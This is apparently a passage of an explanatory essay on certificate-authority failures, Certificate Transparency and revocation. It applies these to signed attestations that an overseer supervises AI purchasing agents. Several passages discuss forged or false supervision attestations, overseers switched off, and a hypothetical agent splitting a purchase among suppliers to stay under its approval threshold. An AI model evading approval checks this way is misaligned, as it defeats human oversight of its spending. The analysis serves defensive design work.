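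Microsoft planned an update that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. On 4 September the crisis committee wanted Microsoft to postpone the update because it might interrupt payments. Officials feared that they would lose credibility if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but calling them unsafe could also cause disruption.

DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state publicly stopped trusting them. The tax administration was still using one type in November, with extra precautions. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that Vasco had predicted the break-in would have little material effect on DigiNotar's business, but DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

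DigiNotar was small, but it was still hard to drop, because a few of its customers were essential and had no replacement certificates ready.

### The weakest accepted authority

Google could have done nothing to make DigiNotar's network safer. Let A be the set of authorities that a browser accepts, and let c_i be the effort needed to get a false signature out of authority i. The effort needed to obtain a false certificate for any domain is then

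min c_i, taken over every i in A.

A domain is only as secure as the weakest authority on the list, whichever one its owner chose. Adding an authority can lower the minimum but never raise it. Comodo's weak point was a partner's account, so c_i depends on the least careful company that can place orders with authority i.

Comodo stayed on the browsers' lists. Its size probably helped, but it could also name all nine false certificates, so browser makers could block exactly those. DigiNotar could not say how many false certificates existed, so the only safe option was to remove the whole authority.

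### Four attempted repairs

Chrome's check on Google's sites is an example of key pinning. The browser stores fingerprints of the keys it expects for a domain and refuses a certificate chain that contains none of them. Browser makers could not do this by hand for the whole web, so a standard published in 2015 let any website send its own pins, which the browser would remember for a set time. A site that lost all its pinned keys could lock out its returning visitors for months. Someone who briefly took over a site could also send malicious pins, which would lock out returning visitors after the real owner regained control. Because of these risks, few sites sent pins. Chrome dropped support for site-supplied pins in 2019 and Firefox in 2020, though browsers can still ship with built-in ones.

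A second approach, the CAA record (Certification Authority Authorization), lets a domain's owner publish in the DNS which authorities may issue certificates for it. Since September 2017, the CA/Browser Forum has required authorities to look up this record before issuing a certificate and to refuse if their name is missing. The check might well have stopped the Comodo orders, because Comodo's own system could have looked up Google's record before signing. It would have done little against DigiNotar's intruder, who controlled the signing servers and could skip it. Browsers don't check CAA records when they receive a certificate.

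An intermediate authority's certificate can restrict it to signing for domains under, say, .nl, and browsers then reject anything else it signs. This limit is called a name constraint. It would have made DigiNotar's false certificate for \*.google.com useless, although google.nl would have remained exposed. Organisations use name constraints for authorities that serve a single company or government. Commercial authorities have little reason to accept one, because they sell certificates for every domain ending to customers all over the world, and Dutch companies also use .com addresses.

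Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, wanted to do without the fixed list of authorities. His Firefox extension, Convergence, appeared in August 2011, shortly before the DigiNotar break-in became public. It compared the certificate the browser received with the ones that several independent servers, called notaries, received from the same site. A user in Iran would have received the false Google certificate while a notary in Germany received the real one, and the mismatch would have triggered a warning. Users chose their notaries and could drop one without losing access to any website.

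Convergence never became part of a major browser. Large sites often use different certificates on different servers, which can look like an attack. Hotel or airport Wi-Fi with a login page blocks outside connections until the user signs in, so the browser can't reach a notary to check that page. Someone would also have had to run notaries for hundreds of millions of users. Most of those users would never have changed the default notaries, so in practice the browser maker would have chosen whom they relied on. Let's Encrypt now applies the idea of comparing views by checking a domain from several points on the network.

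Certificate Transparency, which began in 2013, took yet another approach and made issued certificates public, so that domain owners could search for false ones.

### Forty issuers of supervision statements

Suppose the purchasing agent's supplier accepts attestations of supervision from forty issuers, and the buyer uses a careful one. An intruder who breaks into any of the other thirty-nine can sign a statement that his own key belongs to the buyer's agent, that O watches the agent and that a person approves its large orders. The supplier's software checks the signature, finds the issuer on its list and accepts the intruder's order, and the supplier ships him the goods. He can also attest to a perfect supervision record for an agent of his own under a new name.

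If each of the forty issuers independently has a 1% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that at least one is breached is about 33%. Limiting each issuer to its own customers would reduce the yearly risk that someone forges an attestation in this buyer's name to 1%, the risk at the buyer's own issuer.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a limit of this kind. In their design each organisation runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA, and these authorities form a federation with no common root above them. Two organisations exchange their authorities' public keys before their agents deal with each other. An agent's certificate contains an identifier derived from its public key, its organisation, its role, its issuer and its dates. The receiving side then checks that

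1. an authority in the federation signed the certificate, and the signature is valid;
2. the identifier matches the key that signed the agent's request;
3. the authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate;
4. the certificate is within its dates and nobody has revoked it.

The third check is the name limit. To test it, Nguyen and Husain had one organisation's authority vouch for another organisation's agent, as a breached authority might. They ran each attack in five wordings on five language models, three times each. Without any checks, 75% of these attempts failed, but only because the model that received the request happened to refuse it. With the name limit on, every attempt failed, as expected of a check that compares two names in ordinary code. The experiment ran in a single simulated system with no real organisations. It still shows that a language model's refusals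 offer little protection when another wording or another model can produce a different answer.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a breached authority can still issue false certificates for its own organisation, and that the design doesn't detect stolen keys. Their certificates also contain no statement about supervision. If the buyer's AgentCA added one, the buyer would be vouching for its own oversight. A breach at another company could no longer produce a false statement about the buyer, but a buyer that had switched O off could keep declaring itself supervised.

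An outside auditor that signs only for its own clients would be more independent, but the damage from a breach would depend on how many clients it has. If one auditor served 24,000 of 40,000 buyers, a breach would expose 60% of them, even if the supplier strictly enforced that limit.

Name limits also help less with attesting supervision than with securing websites. An authority that can't sign for google.com can't impersonate that site, but a fraudster can register a new company, become a genuine customer of a careless issuer, and get a false statement about his own agent without impersonating anybody. This matters especially to the supplier, which has never dealt with the buyer and so has no reason to expect a particular company name.

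The supplier also has to find out which issuer each buyer uses. In ATI, exchanging keys settles this in advance, but strangers haven't exchanged keys, and Nguyen and Husain leave how to discover federation members to future work. The buyer could publish its issuer's name at its own web domain, much like a CAA record. The supplier's software could itself check the record before accepting an order, so an intruder at one of the other thirty-nine issuers could not skip the check.

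Pinning may suit suppliers better than it suited websites. A supplier can record which issuer a regular customer uses and call the customer if it changes. A supplier with 300 business customers can probably sort out the occasional false alarm this way, whereas a website that loses its keys can't call millions of visitors. Pinning doesn't help with a customer's first order, because the supplier has no earlier issuer to compare.

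Convergence has no close equivalent for agent supervision, because a notary anywhere in the world can look at Google's certificate but can't see whether O is watching an agent inside the buyer's company. The supplier could ask O directly if it has O's genuine key from a source other than the attestation. O's answer would reveal whether O had agreed to the statement, but not whether O was doing what it had agreed to do.

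A false attestation might also circulate longer than DigiNotar's Google certificate did. Google runs the websites and makes a browser, so the browser could compare the certificate a user received with the keys Google used. The buyer or O would recognise a forged supervision statement immediately, but the intruder would show it only to the supplier. The buyer might first learn of it when it received an invoice for goods it had never ordered.

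## 2013 onward: public logs of certificates

The buyer would learn of the forgery sooner if issuers had to publish every statement they sign. Certificate Transparency (CT) applies this idea to website certificates. Three Google engineers set out the design in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). Anyone can submit a certificate to a public log, and not even the log's operator can remove it without leaving evidence.

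### Submission and the signed promise

An authority usually submits a certificate to the logs just before issuing it:

1. The authority checks the applicant's control of the domain as usual. It then signs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to two or more logs, along with the chain of certificates above it.
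3. Each log's software checks that the chain leads to an authority on its list. This keeps out junk and establishes who signed.
4. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
5. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.
6. A browser that receives the certificate checks the SCTs with the logs' public keys, which came with the browser, and refuses the certificate if it has too few.

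Because a promise is enough, authorities can issue certificates in seconds without waiting for the logs to update. But a false certificate can work in browsers for up to a day before anyone can find it in a log.

### A log of eight certificates

The operator of an ordinary database could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. CT logs therefore store certificates in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one short value. Suppose a log holds eight certificates, c1 to c8. The software hashes each one with a function H to get the 32-byte values h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring values in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and repeats this until only one value, the root, remains.

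```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
         /   \            /   \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6 h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed record is called a tree head. Changing one character in c3 would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root, so the old signature would no longer match.

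An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. Someone who already has c5 and the tree head needs only three hashes from the operator: h6, h78 and h1234. He then computes

h5 = H(c5)

h56 = H(h5, h6)

h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compares the last value with the signed root. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find other inputs that produce the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for SHA-256, the function that CT uses.

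Doubling the number of certificates adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a full tree of n certificates needs log₂ n hashes. For 2^30 certificates, about a billion, that is thirty hashes, or 960 bytes. Anyone can therefore check one certificate without downloading the rest.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held six certificates yesterday, when its root was H(h1234, h56), and holds eight today. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. A reader uses h1234 and h56 to recompute yesterday's root, then uses all three hashes to compute today's, which is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). If both results match the signed roots, the first six certificates are unchanged. An operator who had replaced c3 overnight could not supply a value of h1234 that fits both roots.

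### How an operator could cheat

Browsers check the SCT, but they don't check that the operator added the certificate to the log as promised. A dishonest operator could sign an SCT for a false certificate and never log it. A browser could request an inclusion proof from the log, but the request would reveal to the operator which website the user was visiting. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, examined the major browsers and found none that requests one.

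An operator could also keep two versions of the tree. In the example, the operator could show the victim a version with a false certificate for example.com in position c5, and show everyone else a version with a harmless certificate there. Both versions would pass the inclusion and consistency checks, because each reader compares the log only with what they have already seen of it.

The two versions have different roots, though, and the operator has signed both. If the victim and another reader compared their tree heads, they would have undeniable proof of the fraud. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and other readers to exchange tree heads routinely, a practice they called gossip. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed a gossip system.

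Gossip would not catch an operator who leaves the certificate out of every version, since all readers would see the same root. Treitz used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols to examine what happens when authorities, logs and log monitors cheat. Without additions, CT identifies the guilty party only if the logs are honest. Gossip does not remove the need for honest logs, but SCT auditing can. In SCT auditing, Chrome users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and SCTs they have received, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. These checks cover only participating users and assume that Google's checker is honest. Kong and colleagues note that Chrome audits only a small proportion of SCTs.

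In practice, the main safeguard is that browsers require SCTs from at least two logs run by different operators, so an attack needs more than one dishonest operator. But as Kong and colleagues point out, the authority chooses the logs, and a dishonest authority could choose two operators willing to help it. They propose that a group of log monitors compare what they see and jointly sign the result for browsers. Their prototype ran with 32 monitors and tolerated eight dishonest ones.

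### When browsers began to require logging

Chrome began requiring SCTs for new Extended Validation certificates in 2015. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, as *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) records. Apple also began requiring SCTs in 2018. Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025 and on Android that November.

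These rules govern what browsers accept. Authorities generally have no duty to log the certificates they issue, as Matthew McPherrin explained in a July 2024 discussion on Google Groups. An unlogged certificate may still work in software that doesn't check for SCTs.

Logging makes false certificates visible but doesn't prevent authorities from issuing them. DigiNotar's intruder could still have submitted his Google certificate to two logs, received genuine SCTs and attacked people in Iran the same afternoon. Google could have found the certificate by the next day, rather than seven weeks later, when a user posted a browser warning. Somebody would still have had to read the log, recognise the certificate as false and persuade browser makers to block it. *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (2023), a survey of such systems, observes that only browser makers can act against an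 authority that the logs expose.

Public logs exposed certificates that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, and browsers eventually stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

### How much log monitors miss

A log monitor searches the logs for false certificates. In principle any domain owner can do this, but few have the equipment. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) counted about 2.8 billion records in the 50 main logs in October 2018, which took up more than 15 terabytes. Even a minimal selection of logs grew by 28 gigabytes a day. By 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million new records a day.

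Most owners therefore use a service that searches the logs for them. This adds another third party they must rely on, although CT was supposed to reduce such reliance. Ordinary search services offer no proof that their results are complete. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposed an extension that would let owners verify the notifications they receive.

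Li and colleagues asked five services for all the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. At least one service found a certificate for 982 of these sites.

| Log monitor | Share of known certificates missing | Sites with incomplete results, out of 982 |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 |

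The services did better with less popular sites, which have fewer certificates. Among sites ranked from 500,000 to a million, Censys missed 0.2% and Google 6.7%. Facebook's service took more than four weeks to show all the certificates that the researchers had obtained for a test.

The researchers had no complete list of certificates, so they counted a certificate as "known" if at least one of the five services returned it. The figures omit any certificate that all five missed, so the true gaps could be larger.

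They could also be smaller. In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a mailing list about a later version of the study. Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, replied that the researchers had misused his service by reading only the first page of long results and counting certificates that browsers would reject anyway. When he asked for examples, they couldn't name one certificate that browsers would accept and that was really missing. Ayer has a business to defend, but the data fit his explanation. SSLMate's share of missing certificates fell from 47.1% for the top 1,000 sites to under 1% for sites ranked below 20,000, whose results would rarely fill more than a page. His reply casts doubt on the figure for SSLMate but doesn't explain the gaps at the other four services.

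A follow-up study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is harder to dismiss because it looked for specific faults. It compared six monitoring services over 52 days in 2020 and found 14 potential flaws in their design or software. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case. An attacker who obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have hidden it from anyone who searched for the name in lowercase. Sun and colleagues point out that CT has no mechanism for inspecting log monitors. They propose "watchers" that would regularly send the same query to several services and investigate when the results differ.

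### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public DNS service at the network address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. Devices that encrypt their queries check a certificate for the address itself, because they can't look up a name until they reach a DNS server. An attacker with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and control of the victim's connection could read the queries or send the victim to the wrong websites.

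Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had made an error entering the addresses during internal testing of its system. The certificate that Cloudflare reproduced named a fictional company, "TEST D.D." Most of the domains listed with 1.1.1.1 in the 12 certificates, such as test1.hr, didn't exist. Fina still signed the certificates with its real key, and it could not have properly checked who controlled domains that nobody had registered.

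Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them, but left the other seven unrevoked for between nine days and more than three months. It went on issuing new certificates for the same address even after revoking some quickly.

All 12 certificates were in public logs. Outsiders first drew attention to the problem on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News. Two people then reported it to Cloudflare through its programme for security researchers, but staff misclassified both reports. A message to a public CT mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft within an hour and a half. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

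Cloudflare runs CT logs and alerts customers to certificates that authorities issue for their domains. Its own alerts failed because the system didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also has so many names and certificates that staff couldn't review all the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built adequate filters, so it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not accept Fina by default, although Windows did. Fina said that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

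The discovery also depended on Fina's decision to log the certificates. Most DNS software does not require SCTs, so unlogged certificates would have worked just as well in an attack on a device that accepted Fina. Cloudflare called the detection lucky and advised root programs to consider requiring every authority they accept to log its certificates.

A more complete search service would not have helped Cloudflare much. Cloudflare could have immediately recognised any of the 12 certificates as false, but nobody there looked at them for a year and a half. Once it knew about them, it used crt.sh to investigate.

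### Newer logs and Merkle tree certificates

A second version of the CT standard appeared in December 2021, but Treitz knows of no software that has adopted it. Log operators have instead changed how they publish the existing tree. Newer logs divide it into fixed blocks called tiles, which any file server can deliver. This makes a log cheaper to run and lets it add new certificates in much less than 24 hours. Google planned to finish moving Chrome to tiled logs by the end of 2025.

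A bigger change is under way because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures in today's certificates. The replacement signatures are much larger. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply substituting them would increase the data exchanged at the start of a connection to more than 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections. SCTs make this worse because each one adds another signature.

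*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, combines the certificate and the log. The authority puts a large batch of certificates into a Merkle tree and signs the tree head once. The browser downloads selected tree heads in the background. When it visits a site, the server sends the site's details and an inclusion proof, and the browser recomputes the root as in the example with eight certificates. If the browser already has the right tree head, the server doesn't need to send any of the authority's signatures.

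A trial by Cloudflare and Google covered 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome, and every new certificate had a conventional one as a backup. The largest proofs were 512 bytes, or 16 hashes. In *MTC experiment early results*, Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes for the whole web.

An authority can't issue a Merkle tree certificate without putting it in a tree, so Fina could no longer choose whether to log. A dishonest authority could still show different trees to different people. To prevent this, browser makers plan to require cosigners, organisations that keep a copy of the tree, check that it only grows, and add their own signatures to its head. Apple's September 2026 policy requires three cosignatures and limits these certificates to seven days, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). Chrome's options have ranged from two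 independent copies to a single signature from Chrome itself, according to a presentation on transparency.dev.

As of early December 2026, the new certificates are not yet in general use. Cloudflare has announced its own certificate authority, and *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company has applied to four root programs. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027, according to *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (GeekRadar, 2026). Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to build a similar authority by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (Google, 2026) schedules the first public certificates for early 2027 and a root program open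 to more authorities for the third quarter.

Google is also exploring whether authorities could publish the evidence behind a certificate, so that anyone could repeat the check that the applicant controls the domain. The logs currently contain only the authority's conclusion. Even if the evidence were published, someone who briefly hijacked a domain could pass the check, and only the domain's owner would know that the request was not genuine.

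### Who could notice that nobody is watching

A domain owner can recognise a false certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered. In Treitz's model of Certificate Transparency, the log monitor depends on the owner for this "ground truth". Li and colleagues remark that logs would hardly be necessary if outsiders could easily get this information another way.

Suppose issuers also had to log attestations of supervision, as some drafts for agent certificates recommend. An entry records that O watches the buyer's purchasing agent and that a person approves every order above $10,000. If an intruder obtained this attestation by breaking into an issuer, the buyer could find the entry it never requested and report it, just as a domain owner would report a certificate it never requested.

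If the buyer did order it but has since switched O off, the entry matches the buyer's records. The buyer knows the entry is false but has good reason to keep quiet. Switching O off doesn't change the log, so nobody can discover the problem by reading it.

O is the best-placed log monitor. It knows its customers and can search for attestations that use its name without permission. It could also notice that a customer who pays for supervision of one agent has registered five. But O would have to read the log more carefully than Cloudflare did, and an overseer that takes the fee without supervising anything won't report itself.

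Outsiders could sometimes catch such an overseer by calculating how many orders each reviewer would have to approve. Suppose 4,000 agents in the log name O as the company that approves their large orders, each agent places ten such orders a day, and O has 20 reviewers. Each reviewer would have to approve 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day, or one every 14 seconds. The log would show the number of agents, but outsiders would have to find out the number of reviewers and estimate the number of orders.

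Suppliers and other counterparties see what the agent does. A supplier might receive an order for $50,000 without an approval, or notice that approvals always arrive within two seconds, even at night. But each supplier sees only its own dealings with the agent. If an agent splits a large purchase among four suppliers to stay under the approval threshold, none of the four can tell unless they compare orders, which they may not do if they are competitors. The log of attestations would not reveal the split because it would not contain the orders.

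Auditors can enter the buyer's premises and examine records, and a log would help them choose which buyers to visit. An issuer that supplies its own client list could omit clients that would embarrass it. If suppliers refuse unlogged attestations, however, the log contains every client with a usable attestation, and the auditor can pick at random. If 5% of logged attestations are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one. The auditor must still recognise the false one, and most of the other false attestations will remain undiscovered.

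People usually report incidents after the damage is done. A customer, journalist or researcher who learns that an agent spent $200,000 on useless parts could check in the log whether it had an attestation at the time and who signed it. The issuer could not quietly delete or backdate the entry. This would help to assign blame, and over time it might show that agents attested by one issuer cause more trouble than those attested by another. But no one would notice an unsupervised agent that happened to make no serious mistakes.

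An employee of the buyer or O may know what other outsiders don't. Someone whose manager told him to approve everything, or who switched off the approval step himself, knows that the logged statement is false. A public log would let him see what his employer had promised to strangers. But he risks his job by reporting it, whereas a domain owner who reports a false certificate is protecting its own business.

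Misconduct would also be harder to prove. Two conflicting tree heads prove mathematically that a log operator cheated, but a suspicious certificate does not conclusively prove misconduct, as *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes. In a dispute about supervision, the buyer could claim that O had been watching and saw no reason to intervene.

More frequent entries would reveal some lapses. Every hour, O could log a signed confirmation that it is receiving the agent's actions, and anyone could see if one was missing. For 40,000 agents this comes to 960,000 entries a day, far fewer than website logs already handle. If O's software produced confirmations only while it was connected to the agent, the log would reveal lapses caused by a crashed program or an unpaid bill, but not whether anyone at O was paying attention.

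Issuers could also publish the evidence for their attestations, as Google is considering for domain checks. For a drill, the issuer might record that it submitted an absurd order at 10:02 and that a named employee of O signed a refusal at 10:09. Outsiders could verify the signatures and see when the last drill took place, but they would have to take the issuer's word that the employee hadn't known about the drill beforehand.

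### What a public log would give away

Certificate logs already reveal more than some website owners would like. When a company obtains a certificate for an unannounced service, the logs make the service's name public, and attackers read them to find new targets, as *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* points out. The logs have also made names from internal networks searchable.

A log of agents would expose more sensitive information than a log of certificates. Competitors could see how many purchasing agents a company runs, when it introduced them and who supervises them. If the entry includes the $10,000 threshold, a fraudster would know to send an invoice for $9,900, and could also look for agents without an approval rule.

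A supplier that requested an inclusion proof from the log for each attestation would reveal to the log's operator which buyers it deals with, just as a browser doing the same for certificates would reveal which sites its user visits. The buyer's agent could avoid this by sending the proof with the order, as servers do with Merkle tree certificates.

Replacing the buyer's name with its hash would offer little protection, because anyone can hash every name in a company register and look for matches. A better method is to add a long random number r before hashing and publish only

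H(r, attestation).

The buyer gives r and the attestation to its supplier, who can then check that the log contains that hash. Competitors learn nothing from the hash, but O, the reader best able to spot a forgery, can no longer find one by searching the log for its own name.

The issuer could instead publish O's name and hide everything about the buyer. O could then question any entry it did not recognise, and outsiders could still count the agents O claims to supervise. But the buyer could not search for forgeries in its own name and would have to rely on O to notice them.

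## 2014 onward: withdrawing certificates that are no longer true

Once somebody finds a false certificate in a log, or a true one goes out of date, the authority has to revoke it. The authority can't delete copies that a website or an attacker already holds, so it can only publish a second signed statement that contradicts the first. Browsers have to look for that second statement.

### Lists, live checks and stapling

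The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. The browser downloads the file from an address given in the certificate and searches it for that certificate's serial number. Each list expires, so the authority has to sign a new one regularly even if nothing has changed.

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 certificate revocation lists every day for six months. Half were under 900 bytes, but most websites use authorities with much longer lists. The list for the median certificate was 51 KB, and the largest, from Apple, was 76 MB. A browser that follows the rules has to fetch the whole list to look up one certificate before it shows the page.

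The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check a single certificate without downloading a list of revoked ones. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority, which returns a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually less than 1 KB long. The browser can reuse the response for several days, but the authority learns which websites each internet address visits.

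With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the authority's signed answer and sends it with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the authority, and the website can't forge the answer. But each site's administrator has to switch stapling on, and most didn't. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only 3% of certificates were hosted exclusively on servers that supported it. *Certificate revocation*, by the survey company Netcraft, gives a much higher figure of 24%.

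### Why browsers fail open

Sometimes a browser can't check whether a certificate has been revoked, because the authority's server is down or something on the network blocks the request. The certificate standard classifies the status as "undetermined" and doesn't specify what the browser should do. If the browser refuses the page (fails closed), an outage at one authority takes all its customers' websites offline for that browser's users. They will probably blame the browser, since a rival that accepts the certificate still loads the page. Most browser makers therefore chose to accept the certificate (fail open).

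This makes the check weakest against the attacker it is meant to stop. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to get between the victim and the website, for example by running the café's Wi-Fi, and from there he can also block the query to the authority. Netcraft credits this argument to Adam Langley, a Google engineer. Liu and colleagues still preferred failing closed. They thought users' complaints would push authorities to run more reliable servers, and that ordinary content delivery networks could keep the answers available.

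Websites could get a certificate marked "must-staple", which tells browsers to refuse the certificate unless a stapled answer comes with it, but few did. When the hosting company WordPress VIP stopped stapling in 2025, it found that no active customer had such a certificate, according to its *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025).

### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a bug called Heartbleed in its encryption software, which many web servers use. OpenSSL let a visitor test a connection by sending a short text and its length, and the server would send the text back. Vulnerable versions didn't check the length, so a visitor could send one character, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. By repeating this, an attacker could collect passwords and even the server's private key, and OpenSSL kept no record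 of the requests.

Administrators of vulnerable servers had to install the corrected software, get a certificate for a new key, and have the old certificate revoked. If they skipped the last step, anyone who had stolen the old key could still impersonate the site.

Researchers can rarely tell how many certificates should have been revoked, but Heartbleed gave them a starting date and a list of affected servers. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used weekly internet scans to follow certificates for the million most popular domains. On servers that had been vulnerable, including those since repaired, they found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have taken. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced only 27% of these certificates, and authorities had revoked fewer than 13%.

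Even when owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases. Another 4% of the replacements used the same key as before, so a thief who had the old key could use it with the new certificate.

People caused most of the delay. In 95% of cases, authorities were signing new revocation lists at least daily, so they could have added a certificate within hours of a request. But revocations dropped sharply on each of the three weekends after the announcement. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because website administrators or the authorities' employees were off work. Some administrators may also have assumed that nobody had attacked their server, which was reasonable for a small site but impossible for them to confirm.

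Without revocation, some of the exposed certificates would have remained valid until 2020. Zhang and colleagues recommended shorter lifetimes for this reason.

### Which browsers looked

Revocation protects only people whose software checks for it. Liu and colleagues built 244 test websites with different kinds of revoked certificates and unreachable status servers, and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table gives the results for an ordinary website's own certificate.

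| Browser in 2015 | Noticed that it was revoked | Refused it when the status was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | No |
| Opera 31 | Yes | No |
| Firefox 40 | Only through OCSP | No |
| Chrome 44 | No, only for EV certificates | No |
| All mobile browsers tested | No | No |

Internet Explorer 11 came closest to the full set of checks but still accepted some chains when it couldn't get the status of a certificate higher in the chain. The stock Android browser and Chrome on Android asked websites for a stapled answer but ignored it, even when it was "revoked".

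The same study checked the status of about five million valid certificates from internet scans. By March 2015 authorities had revoked more than 8% of those that hadn't yet expired, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before the bug, the share was just over 1%. About 0.6% of the certificates websites were still using had been revoked, including one at vpn.trade.gov. The administrators had probably replaced the certificate on some machines and forgotten others. Since so few browsers checked for revocation, most visitors would have seen no warning to report to them.

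Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for either a revocation list or an OCSP server, so a browser could not check whether they had been revoked.

### Summaries sent to the browser

Chrome skipped most live checks because Google instead collected revocation lists itself, selected some of the entries, and sent them to every copy of Chrome in a file called a CRLSet. An attacker on the café's Wi-Fi can't block a list that Chrome has already downloaded, and the authority doesn't learn which sites anyone visits.

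Google limited Chrome's list of revoked certificates to 250 KB, so it left out almost all revocations. Liu and colleagues found 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in it, or 0.35%. Google meant to include only the most important ones, but for the 1,000 most popular domains the list had just 41 of 392. Revocations that were included usually appeared within two days. Google also removed entries early, typically about six months before the certificate expired, after which Chrome would accept the certificate again.

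Liu and colleagues proposed storing the list as a Bloom filter, a row of bits that are all 0 at first. To add a certificate, the software computes several hashes of its serial number, each of which points to a position in the row, and changes those bits to 1. To look a certificate up, the browser checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the certificate is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, although other certificates may have set those bits by chance. For a false alarm rate p, the filter needs

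−ln p / (ln 2)²

bits per entry, or about 9.6 bits for a rate of 1%. A 250 KB file could then hold roughly 210,000 revocations, whereas Google's held at most 25,000 during the study. After a match, the browser would confirm it with the full list.

CRLite, which Firefox now uses, avoids that last step. Certificate Transparency logs list nearly all the certificates that browsers accept, so Mozilla can test each one against the filter in advance and correct the false alarms. With 10,000 revoked certificates and a million good ones, a filter with a 1% error rate wrongly matches about 10,000 good certificates. In the original design, a second filter lists those, a third corrects the second, and so on until no errors remain. The browser can then check any logged certificate on the user's own computer. CRLite still depends on someone having asked the authority to revoke the certificate.

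### Trustico's 23,000 private keys

A dispute in February 2018 concerned who may ask for a certificate to be withdrawn. Trustico, a British company, resold certificates under Symantec's brands. According to SecurityWeek, DigiCert had taken over Symantec's certificate business a few months earlier, browser makers were planning to reject older Symantec certificates, and Trustico was moving its customers to Comodo products.

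Trustico, a reseller, asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates that its customers were using. In *How do you handle mass revocation requests?*, Rowley (2018) gave DigiCert's account to Mozilla's mailing list. DigiCert held that the certificates belonged to the website owners, so a reseller could not have them revoked without the owners' permission or proof that somebody else had the private keys. On 27 February Trustico's chief executive supplied that proof by emailing DigiCert roughly 23,000 of his customers' private keys. The rules require an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that its key is compromised, and DigiCert (2018) said the email had left it no choice.

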